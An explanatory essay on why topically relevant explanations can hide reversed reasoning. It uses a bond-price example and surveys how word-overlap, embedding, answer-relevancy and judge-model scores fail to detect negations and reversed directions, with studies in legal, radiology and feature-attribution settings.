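# Why topically relevant explanations can hide wrong reasoning

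## What it means for an explanation to be on topic and wrong

An explanation of an answer is any text or display that a person or system gives as the reason for it. Students write explanations in exams, doctors give them to patients, and language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) produce them on request for almost any answer. Readers may want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe the answer, learn about the subject, or find out how the answer came about. These uses call for different qualities, and an explanation can have one and lack another. An explanation is on topic and wrong when it mentions every concept that bears on the question but relates those concepts the wrong way round. This is easy to miss because common automatic scores compare texts by topic, and because people often read an explanation without knowing the answer.

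### A bond and two explanations

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower pays a fixed amount each year, the coupon, and repays the face value at the end. Take a new ten-year bond with a face value of 1,000 dollars and a 3% coupon, which comes to 30 dollars a year. Just after its sale, the market interest rate rises from 3% to 4%. What happens to the bond's price? Consider two explanations:

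- Explanation A: "Existing bonds now pay less than new ones, so their price falls."
- Explanation B: "Existing bonds now pay less than new ones, so their price rises."

They differ in one word, and A is right. To check, ask what a buyer who can earn 4% elsewhere would give for the old bond's payments. A payment due in *n* years is worth that payment divided by 1.04ⁿ today, so the price is

30/1.04 + 30/1.04² + … + 30/1.04¹⁰ + 1,000/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 243 + 676 = 919.

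The same sum with 1.03 in place of 1.04 comes to exactly 1,000, so the rise in rates has cost the bond's owner about 81 dollars. If the market rate fell to 2% instead, the price would rise to about 1,090. The SEC, the US securities regulator, gives a similar example in its *Investor Bulletin* on fixed-rate bonds, with nine years left to run and half-yearly coupons. Its 3% bond drops to 925 dollars when rates rise to 4% and climbs to 1,082 when they fall to 2%.

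A person who writes B may be confusing the bond's price with its yield to maturity, the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price and holds the bond to the end. When rates rise, the price drops and the yield goes up, in this case from 3% to 4%. B's conclusion would be true if it said "yield" instead of "price".

### What topical relevance compares

Topical relevance is the degree to which an explanation mentions the concepts that bear on the question, regardless of what it claims about them. We can write an explanation as E = (C, R, k), where C is the set of concepts, R is the set of relations between them, each with a direction, and k is the conclusion. Of these, topical relevance depends only on C. The bond example needs three concepts: the market rate, the existing bond's relative pay (its coupon compared with a new bond's) and the price. A plus sign means that two quantities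 move together, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions.

```
A:  C = {rate, relative pay, price}
    R = {rate → relative pay: −,   relative pay → price: +}
    k = price falls

B:  C = {rate, relative pay, price}
    R = {rate → relative pay: −,   relative pay → price: −}
    k = price rises
```

(In both texts the word "so" carries the relation between pay and price.) If C* is the set of concepts that a good answer needs, then

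relevance(E) = |C ∩ C*| / |C*|,

which is 3/3 for A and 3/3 for B. Neither R nor k appears in the formula, so no reversal can lower the score. Two relations with two possible signs each, and two possible conclusions, make eight different explanations out of these three concepts. All eight have full relevance. Four of them end with the right conclusion, and only one, A, also has both relations right.

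The score also depends on the choice of C*. A good explanation of the falling price could use discounting, since money due in the future is worth less today at a higher rate. That explanation never mentions new bonds or relative pay, so it scores 2/3 against the three concepts above, lower than B's score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes researchers who grade a model's explanation by its closeness to a single human one, since people explain the same decision in different ways.

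Logicians knew that an argument could be on topic and wrong long before machines wrote explanations. In the thirteenth century, William of Sherwood gave this example of a bad argument: Socrates is running at one time and is not running at another, therefore Socrates is both running and not running. In *Ignoratio Elenchi*, a 1980 article on arguments that miss the point, Walton assigned each proposition a set of topics and called two propositions related if their sets overlap. "Bananas are yellow" and "Bananas are nutritious" are related because both are about bananas. The argument about Socrates also passes this test, and Walton concluded that a correct argument must also not lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

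Walton and Macagno (2016), in *Profiles of Dialogue for Relevance*, distinguish topical relevance from what they call probative relevance, which a proposition has if it figures in some chain of argument for or against the claim at issue. In one of their examples, a novelist described Windsor, Ontario, as grimy, and a Canadian senator responded by praising, among other things, its fine schools. The schools are on topic because they are in Windsor, but they have no bearing on whether the city is grimy. B is a subtler case because the fact it cites, that existing bonds now pay less than new ones, does bear on their price, but as evidence *against* B's conclusion. Since Walton and Macagno's definition counts arguments on both sides, B meets even this stricter standard of relevance.

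A reversal stays on topic because it changes what a sentence claims about its subject without changing the subject. In *Truth, Topicality, and Transparency*, Hawke, Hornischer and Berto (2024) argue that a sentence's content has two separate components, its truth-conditions (the circumstances in which it is true) and its subject matter. "Jane is a lawyer" and "Jane is not a lawyer" are both about Jane's profession, but they cannot both be true. Similarly, "rises" and "falls" both answer the question of which way the price moves, though they are not exact negations, since a price can also stand still. Philosophers dispute whether truth-conditions settle subject matter, but the bond example needs only the point that subject matter does not settle truth, which the lawyer sentences show.

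### Direction, correctness and soundness

Direction is which way a stated relation runs. For bonds, a plus or minus sign shows it. Other fields might instead use labels such as must and may, before and after, or supports and opposes. B gets one direction wrong, between pay and price, which is enough to reverse the conclusion.

An explanation is correct if its claims and conclusion are true. B gets both its conclusion and its reason wrong, since the price does not rise and lower pay does not push it up. B is right that existing bonds now pay less than new ones. If anything, this makes B more dangerous, because a reader who checks that claim will find that it is true.

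Soundness is whether the stated premises are true and support the stated conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a strict version for deductive arguments. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Everyday reasoning about bonds is looser than deduction, so the premises need only support the conclusion, but the same two-part test applies. In the notation, we check each sign against the facts and then multiply the signs along the chain. For A, minus times plus gives minus, so a higher rate means a lower price, which agrees with A's conclusion. For B, minus times minus gives plus, which also agrees with its conclusion. B's premises therefore support its conclusion, and B is unsound only because one of them is false.

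Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built these distinctions into a scheme for labelling the reasoning steps that language models write. Annotators mark whether each step is relevant to the question, whether an outside source supports its facts, and whether it follows from the earlier steps. One example reasons that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, so Texas has the larger population. As in B, the reasoning is relevant and the inference is valid, but a fact is wrong, in this case the figure for Texas. The scheme also does not penalise irrelevant steps, so adding a true remark about who issues bonds would make A less relevant but no less correct.

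### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility and faithfulness depend on things outside its subject matter. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, or how closely it resembles one a person would write. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reports what actually produced the answer.

Researchers usually trace the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), although Jacovi and Goldberg credit earlier work. Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) had already contrasted descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, with persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that conflating plausibility and faithfulness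 is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real grounds. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a medical explanation full of technical terms can convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flaw. A bond trader would reject B at a glance. Somebody who has never owned a bond might accept it because, like A, it is short, names sensible things, and connects them with "so".

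Faithfulness depends on the system that gave the answer, so a reader can't judge it from the text alone. A quiz program might pick "falls" because that option came last in the list, and then print explanation A. Everything in A is true, but A is unfaithful because none of it played any part in the choice. Another program might contain the rule that lower pay means a higher price, answer "rises", and print B, which is faithful but false. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. This is slightly too strong, because whoever wrote the quiz program knows it picks the last option and can tell that A is unfaithful, but it is a fair description of an ordinary reader using a large language model.

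They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process behind an answer. Measuring the degree is still hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

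The word "correctness" can mislead here. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes a line of research that uses it to mean an explanation's accuracy about the AI system. In that sense, B is correct when it comes from the program with the backwards rule. It is safer to use "correctness" for truth about bonds and "faithfulness" for truth about the program. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on systems that answer questions about images, also distinguishes faithfulness from giving the right argument for the task.

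### Four ways to fail

These terms can describe exactly what went wrong in a given case. The table lists four failures on the bond question, all with full topical relevance. The signs are for rate → relative pay and relative pay → price, in that order. The correct signs are − and +.

| Failure | Example | Signs and conclusion | Properties it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation, reversed conclusion | "Existing bonds now pay less than new ones, so their price rises." | −, −, rises | Direction, correctness, soundness |
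| Sound steps, opposite final answer | "Existing bonds now pay less than new ones, and buyers give less for a bond that pays less. Answer: the price rises." | −, +, rises | Correctness (of the conclusion), soundness |
| Right answer, wrong steps | "Existing bonds now pay more than new ones, and buyers give less for a bond that pays more, so the price falls." | +, −, falls | Direction, correctness (of the steps), soundness |
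| Correct argument that did not produce the answer | A program picks "falls" because it came last in the list, then prints explanation A. | −, +, falls | Faithfulness |

Plausibility is missing from the last column because it depends on who is reading. Any of the four could convince somebody.

An explanation may give sound steps showing that a price falls, then answer that it rises. Readers who follow the steps will work out the right answer, but those who skip to the end will be misled. The mismatch is also a reason to doubt the explanation's faithfulness, because steps that lead to "falls" cannot on their own have produced "rises". Either the system made an error at the very end or something other than the steps decided the answer.

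Anyone who checks only the answer will miss wrong steps that lead to a right one, since an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. In the table's example, two errors cancel because each reverses a sign, which leaves the sign of the product unchanged. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that people also use reasoning steps for debugging and teaching, where one bad step can do harm later even though the final answer was right. A student who learned about bonds from that explanation would get this question right, but would then wrongly expect buyers to pay more for a bond with a 3% coupon than for an otherwise identical one with a 5% coupon.

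How much it matters that a correct argument is unfaithful depends on what the reader wants from it. An investor who wants to understand bonds can learn from explanation A, wherever it came from. But the explanation can seriously mislead someone deciding whether to trust the quiz program, because the program will answer "rises" if the options change places. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right for the person judging the program but too sweeping for the investor, who can check A against the price of 919. Their proposal that people treat a model's explanation as an argument to weigh, rather than a record of how the model decided, suits the investor better.

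## Why similarity and relevance scores miss a reversed meaning

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so developers often use software to score them. Much of this software compares a new text with a reference, which is a text known to be correct. When explanation A is the reference, the common scores rate explanation B almost as highly as an exact copy of A, even though B gets the direction of the bond's price change wrong.

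### Counting shared words

The oldest scores count the words that two texts have in common. BLEU, a score for translations, uses precision, which is the share of the new text's words that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, a score for summaries, mainly uses recall, which is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the new text. Both can count runs of several words as well as single words, which makes them somewhat sensitive to word order.

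A and B have twelve words each and differ only in the last. B's precision against A is therefore:

```
single words     11/12 ≈ 0.92
runs of two      10/11 ≈ 0.91
runs of three     9/10 = 0.90
runs of four       8/9 ≈ 0.89
```

BLEU typically takes the geometric mean of these four figures, which here simplifies to (8/12)^¼ ≈ 0.90 out of 1. (BLEU also penalizes short texts, but B is as long as A.) A third explanation, C, is "When rates go up, old bonds lose value because buyers can earn more elsewhere." C is right and B is wrong, but C scores far lower because "bonds" is the only word it shares with A. Its single-word precision is 1/14, or 0.07, and its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with A.

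Reordering a sentence's words can reverse its meaning. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that, when the reference is "The cat sat on a mat", ROUGE typically scores "The mat sat on a cat" higher than "My cat sat on a rug". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) note in *BERTScore* that BLEU, if it counts runs of at most two words, barely penalises changing "A because B" to "B because A", especially when A and B are long phrases. This is a serious gap when scoring explanations, because the change swaps cause and effect.

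### BERTScore

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to recognise rewordings like C. It replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity, in four steps:

1. BERT, an early language model, turns each word of both texts into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the word and on its neighbours.
2. For each pair of words, one from each text, the program computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.
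3. Each word keeps only its best match in the other text. The average over the reference's words is the recall R, and the average over the new text's words is the precision P.
4. The final score is F = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose that the eleven words A and B share match perfectly, and write s for the cosine between "falls" and "rises". If these two are each other's best match, then P, R and F all equal (11 + s)/12. Even with s = 0, as though the two words had nothing in common, B would get 0.92. (The real figure may be a little lower, because changing the last word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours.)

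In practice s tends to be well above 0. BERT learned its vectors by guessing hidden words from the words around them, and "falls" and "rises" both fit a sentence such as "After the announcement, the price of the bond ___". Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021) say in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* that the main problem with such scores is that words with opposite meanings usually occur in similar contexts. In one of their examples, BERTScore gave 0.85 to a machine-translated tweet that read "What is this amount of anger, I don't understand!" when the correct translation had "happiness" instead of "anger". METEOR, an older score that matches words and their synonyms, gave 0.92 to a translation of a tweet about a terrorist attack that dropped the "not" from "God would not forgive", and only 0.93 to a version that kept the negation.

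BERTScore still improves on counting matching words. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", mixed with true paraphrases. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore's AUC was 0.685, down from 0.761 on ordinary pairs of questions. The AUC for BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, fell from 0.707 to 0.527, close to guessing.

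### Whole-text embeddings and negation

Newer scores often turn each text into a single vector, called an embedding, and measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine between their embeddings. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine recent embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The test compared this sentence with its negation and with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters had judged nearly equivalent. Eight of the nine models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score. In one model, the negation scored 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

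This sentence was a hard case. Across many pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the models ranked the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average. For pairs rated one step lower, as roughly equivalent, they ranked the negation higher about half the time. Cao partly attributes this to the human ratings. The usual scale runs from 0 for different topics to 1 for complete equivalence, and it has no rule for scoring a sentence against its negation. Developers who tune a model to match these ratings are therefore largely rewarding it for matching topics.

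Researchers knew about the trouble with "not" well before these models, as *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) recounts. In 2020, Ettinger removed the category word from sentences like "a robin is a bird" and found that BERT filled the gap with the same word with or without "not" in the sentence. Later studies found the same weakness in scores built on BERT. In one of them, Koch and colleagues found that most ways of damaging a sentence lowered the scores, but negating it left them relatively high.

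As a remedy, Anschütz and colleagues trained a scoring model, NegBLEURT, on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased pairs. On a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, its sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20, an established score in the same family. Training on negation helped much less with other changes in meaning, such as opposites (0.38 against 0.09) and replaced numbers (0.09 against 0.05). They also retrained an embedding model on the same data, and its score on search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. That makes sense, because somebody who searches for "bond prices rise" usually also wants the article that explains why they fall.

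Cao's remedy avoids this drawback by leaving the embeddings unchanged. It gives extra weight to the dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, and only for tasks where negation matters. On a test that mixes negations with opposites, where guessing gets 33%, learning the weights from 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%. The embeddings must therefore contain information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity barely reflects.

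### How a topic score passes its checks

Developers do check a score before they rely on it, and Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, explains why the checks can miss all this. The argument concerns scores for simplified legal texts, but it applies to any score that is supposed to measure meaning:

1. Two checks are in common use. A text paired with itself must get the highest score, and a text paired with an unrelated one must get the lowest.
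2. An identical pair agrees in topic, wording and meaning, while an unrelated pair agrees in none of them. From one check to the other, all three change together.
3. A score that depends only on topic, or only on wording, will therefore pass both checks.
4. So passing them does not show that a score measures meaning.

The relevance formula from the bond example illustrates the third step. It passes the checks because it gives A 3/3 when A is its own reference and gives a cake recipe 0/3, but it also gives B 3/3.

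A score can correlate with human ratings without detecting wrong answers. The survey *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) found that the inventors of most scores reported how well they correlate with human ratings on some task. But Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, imagines a score that measures only how hard a question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this score would correlate with human ratings, yet it could never tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. In Brabant's study of 96 questions, raters gave off-topic answers 1 point out of 5 and factually incorrect ones 2 points. A score that detected only topic could also correlate somewhat with ratings on such a scale.

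Five law students rated how well 297 simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. Baral found that their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the difference in length between the original and simplified clauses, but at only 0.48 with the best of the BERTScore, embedding and entailment scores. The most frequent error was leaving something out, which shortens a text, so length was a fairly good guide to lost meaning. But replacing "must" with "may" doesn't change the number of words, so comparing word counts would miss it.

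### LexFlip

Baral's LexFlip test examines what a score measures by changing a sentence's meaning while keeping its topic and nearly all its wording. It contains 373 pairs of French sentences. Each pair consists of a sentence from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act or Highway Safety Code and a copy with one small edit that changes its legal force. For instance, replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may) turns a duty into a choice. Other edits drop a negation, swap the insurer and the insured, multiply an amount by ten, turn "all" into "some", or exchange "before" and "after". The original and edited sentences have a mean Jaccard index of 0.93 (the number of distinct words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either). An automatic filter removed edits that produced bad French, so that the edited sentences could not be identified by their grammar alone.

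Raw scores are hard to compare because each score uses a different part of its scale. LexFlip therefore measures the drop as a share of the score's own working range. Let m be the score, s the original sentence, s′ the edited one and u an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. Then

margin fraction = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u)).

A value of 0 means that the edited sentence scores as well as the original itself, and 1 means that it scores as badly as an unrelated sentence. For BERTScore with a French language model, the calculation is

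(1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.018 / 0.807 ≈ 0.022.

The most successful method used an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Baral ran it in both directions and kept the lower result. If the new sentence does not follow from the original, it has added something, and if the original does not follow from the new sentence, something has gone missing. This gives

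(0.784 − 0.265) / (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.519 / 0.774 ≈ 0.67.

| Score | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Judge model | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, a sentence embedding | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
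| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

All seven BERTScore and embedding variants had smaller margins (0.022 to 0.039) than plain word overlap. Word overlap gives no credit for the changed word, whereas the newer scores give partial credit for an opposite. The entailment model would have failed the first of the usual checks, because it scored a sentence paired with itself only 0.78 on average and reached the customary 99% threshold on just 1.3% of the sentences.

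The margin also depended on the type of edit. Averaged over all thirteen scores in the test, it was 0.333 for dropping a negation, 0.069 for exchanging "and" with "or", and 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured. Anyone who tests a score on negation alone will probably overestimate how well it detects changes in meaning.

A judge model, a language model that grades texts, was better than the similarity scores but still lenient. Baral asked DeepSeek's chat model to rate each pair out of ten and to deduct a point for every legal error, as the law students had done. On average it gave identical pairs 10.00, unrelated pairs 1.06 and edited pairs 6.69. This leniency came largely from the rubric, because a clause that says the opposite of the original contains, on a strict count, one error. In a comparison of prompts, the margin was 0.421 with the full rubric and rose to 0.687 with a bare instruction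 that left out its list of error types. Repeating a prompt moved the margin by only 0.002, so chance does not explain the gap. The judge also rated the two directions of the same edit differently. Turning "must" into "may" got 4.72, and turning "may" into "must" got 8.02, though both change the law. (A persuasive rationale can also sway a judge model, which is a separate problem.)

### Objections to the test

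The similarity scores did rank the identical pair above the edited one every time, but a strict cutoff, say 0.99, would reject correct rewordings along with the reversals. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, C. Frias (2026) found that reversals people would naturally write had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful rewrites, because negating a sentence takes only a word or two while rephrasing it replaces nearly every word.

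Frias also audited a guard in a working system of AI agents. The guard was meant to detect rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original, and it raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, because they all scored 0.832 or higher. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. Raising the cutoff would not have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, overlapping with the scores of the bad ones.

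Some embedding models can still partly distinguish a reversed meaning from a paraphrase. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best models told them apart with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, while the model in the audited guard was near chance. The comparison used only ten pairs per group and one annotator, but it fits Cao's finding that embeddings contain some usable information about negation. It also suggests that some studies have exaggerated how badly embeddings miss reversals, because they compared reversals that were close to the original wording with paraphrases that were far from it. However, deployed scores will usually have to handle the same combination of close reversals and distant paraphrases.

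Developers train entailment models on sentence pairs full of negations, opposites and changes from "all" to "some", which are much like LexFlip's edits. Baral concedes that the entailment model's margin of 0.670 may reflect familiarity with the form of the edit and not any grasp of its legal effect. Frias's study supports this concern. An entailment model had an AUC of 0.831 on one set of instructions and 0.533 on another set from a separate writing session. The second figure rests on only 40 pairs and has a wide interval (0.36 to 0.71), so the model may have been somewhat better than chance, but it clearly did not repeat its first result. Zhang and colleagues report something similar for word swaps. A version of BERT trained on ordinary question pairs scored 0.351, worse than guessing, and one also trained on swapped pairs scored 0.831.

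LexFlip also has no paraphrase control, which would make edits of the same size without changing the meaning. Without one, the entailment model might have responded to any edit, even a harmless synonym for "must". This weakens the case for entailment but not the case against similarity scores, which barely changed even when the meaning did.

No lawyers checked the labels, so some could be wrong. Baral treats replacing "must" with "may" as a change to the law by definition, which is hard to dispute, and reports less clear-cut edits, such as changes of connective, separately. Suppose a score fell by half its range on every edit that truly changed the law and didn't fall on the others. Its average drop would be as small as 0.022 only if fewer than one edit in twenty had changed the law. Mislabelling on that scale is not credible, so it doesn't explain why the similarity scores failed. The entailment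 model's high margin is much less certain.

### A dropped "no" in radiology reports

Many of the short statements radiologists use to describe scans say that something is absent. "No effusion" means no abnormal build-up of fluid, and dropping the "no" turns a normal finding into an abnormal one. Software that drafts such reports is now common enough in research to need automatic scoring. *RadMatch* (2026) notes that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore give low scores to paraphrases but miss factual errors, and that scores based on medical concepts handle negation poorly.

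*RaTEScore* (2024) introduced a test with the paraphrase control that LexFlip lacks. A language model rewrote each of 847 reports twice, once with synonyms and once to express the opposite. A good metric should score the synonym version higher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 599 reports in *RadSEM*, and their own scoring method rated the correct version higher in 597 of them.

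In this method, a language model breaks both reports into statements that each make one claim about one part of the body. It then pairs statements that agree, and never pairs two that cannot both be true. "Effusion" and "no effusion" therefore earn no credit for their shared word, and both count as errors. Ordinary code computes the final score from the paired and unpaired statements, so a doctor can look up which statement lowered the report's score. The result comes from the method's developers, who built it to catch this kind of error, so it may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

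The same rule would catch the error in explanation B. B's first claim, that existing bonds now pay less than new ones, would match a claim in A. But "the price rises" would match nothing in A, because it contradicts "the price falls".

### Answer relevancy

All the scores so far need a reference text, and developers often have none. This is common with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and hands the best passages to a language model, which then writes an answer. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed several scores that work without a reference. One of them, answer relevancy, compares the answer with the question in a roundabout way. A language model reads the answer and makes up questions that it could be answering, three by default. The program then embeds these questions and the real one, and averages the cosines:

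answer relevancy = (1/N) · Σ cos(E(gᵢ), E(q)),

where q is the real question, g₁ to g_N are the made-up ones and E(·) is the embedding. If the answer is incomplete or rambles, the made-up questions drift away from the real one and the score drops.

In an example from Ragas' documentation page *Response Relevancy*, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place, the answer is January 15, 1967, and the score is 0.917. An answer with the wrong year would lead to much the same generated questions, and so to much the same score. In the bond example, a model could generate "What happens to the price of existing bonds when new ones pay more?" from either A or B. Turning the answer into a question removes the direction of the price change, which is the part B gets wrong.

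Es and colleagues wrote that the score ignores factuality, and the documentation repeats this. *RESIN* (2026), which uses the score to evaluate a question-answering system, also warns that an incorrect answer can still be relevant. But the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, whose entries the OECD does not vet or endorse, describes a high value as a sign that the response fully addresses the question, with no warning about accuracy. The original validation used questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and compared normal answers with deliberately incomplete ones, but did not involve wrong answers. The score agreed with human annotators on which answer was more relevant in 78% of cases.

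A companion score, which Es and colleagues call "faithfulness", comes closer to measuring correctness. A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each against the retrieved passages. The score is the share of statements that the passages support, so it measures faithfulness to the documents, not to the process that produced the answer. It agreed with the annotators in 95% of cases. B's claim that the price rises should fail this check if the search had found the SEC's bulletin on bonds, but it could pass if the search had found a web page that confuses price with yield.

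## Naming the right factors with the wrong direction of effect

A single similarity score doesn't distinguish between leaving out a factor and reversing its effect. Researchers can tell these errors apart when an explanation gives each factor a direction they can check. Feature attributions give that direction as the sign of a number. A feature is one piece of information a prediction program receives about a case, such as a loan applicant's salary. Its attribution measures how far it pushed the prediction up (positive) or down (negative).

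SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, compares the program's predictions with and without a feature, for every combination of the other features, and averages the differences. Suppose that a bank's program estimates the risk that an applicant will default, using two features:

```
neither feature       30%
bankruptcy only       50%
salary only           20%
both                  45%
```

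Adding the applicant's past bankruptcy raises the estimate by 20 points without the salary and by 25 points with it, so its average attribution is +22.5. Adding the salary lowers the estimate by 10 points without the bankruptcy and by 5 points with it, which averages to −7.5. The two attributions sum to +15, the difference between 30% and 45%. A correct written explanation would be "The bankruptcy raised the estimated risk and the salary lowered it."

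### Feature agreement and sign agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use feature attributions at work. Of these, 21 relied most on which features ranked highest, and 19 also considered the direction of each feature's effect critical. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

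Almost none of them compared the raw numbers, because different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined measures that use only the *k* features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign when choosing them:

feature agreement = (features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

sign agreement = (features in both lists with the same sign) / *k*

Rank agreement instead requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists. Here are two explanations of one loan denial, with *k* = 3 and a plus sign for a push towards denial:

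| Feature | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Salary | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Length of loan | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Feature agreement is 3/3 = 1, and so is rank agreement. Sign agreement is 0/3 = 0.

Sign agreement can also be low because the lists contain different features, so dividing it by feature agreement gives a better measure of whether the methods agree on direction. In one test on images, two attribution methods had a feature agreement of 0.954 and a sign agreement of 0.922, so they gave the same sign to about 97% of the features they shared.

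Two attribution methods can agree with each other and both be wrong. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with the results of direct interventions. As GPT-2 Small, an early language model, read film reviews, they strengthened 116 features of its internal state one at a time and measured whether the model leaned more towards "wonderful" or "awful" as the next word. The attributions came from a simple classifier trained on the same features. SHAP correlated at 0.26 with the size of the measured effects but at −0.05 with their direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.

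Averaging the SHAP values probably explains part of the failure on direction. For a classifier like this one, a feature's SHAP value changes sign depending on whether the feature is above or below its usual level. The average over many sentences is therefore near zero, whether the feature raises or lowers the classifier's output. The classifier's weights avoid this problem, and they correlated with the measured direction at 0.41.

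### Turning attributions into prose

Few loan applicants can make sense of an attribution such as +0.135, so developers have language models turn the numbers into written accounts. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed a way to score these accounts:

1. A language model receives a table of the four most important features, with their SHAP values, their actual values and their averages, and writes about ten sentences.
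2. A second model reads the account and extracts each feature's rank, sign and value.
3. Ordinary code compares these with the table and computes a separate accuracy for each.

The extraction was reliable. It flagged all 60 accounts that a model had written from scrambled tables and only one of 53 correct accounts.

With a detailed prompt that stressed rank and sign, four leading models of the time got 96–99% of the signs right, about as many as human writers did. With a bare prompt, they got only 77–92% of the signs right but still got 94–97% of the values right, so copying a number is evidently easier than keeping track of the direction of its effect.

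Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then reversed every sign in the tables, so that scoring goals, for instance, appeared to hurt a football team's chance of a man-of-the-match award. The models restored 15–31% of the original signs, compared with the roughly 4% expected from their usual error rate. In the student data, they most often restored the sign for the number of classes a student had failed, which the reversal had made look helpful. The accounts' embedding similarity to human-written ones fell by at most about 0.01, from around 0.92, so a topic score would have missed nearly all of this.

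In that experiment, the models' expectations were right and the table was wrong. But the same habit produces errors when a prediction program has learned something surprising. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain unfavourable predictions in 400 cases involving borrowers, employees and students. Each explanation had to cover the three most important features.

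| Model | Features mentioned | Values right | Signs right | Ranks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 99.6% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 94.3% | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The models have almost equal scores in the first column. But the two small models at the bottom are much weaker than 71% or 76% suggests, because guessing gets about half of the signs right.

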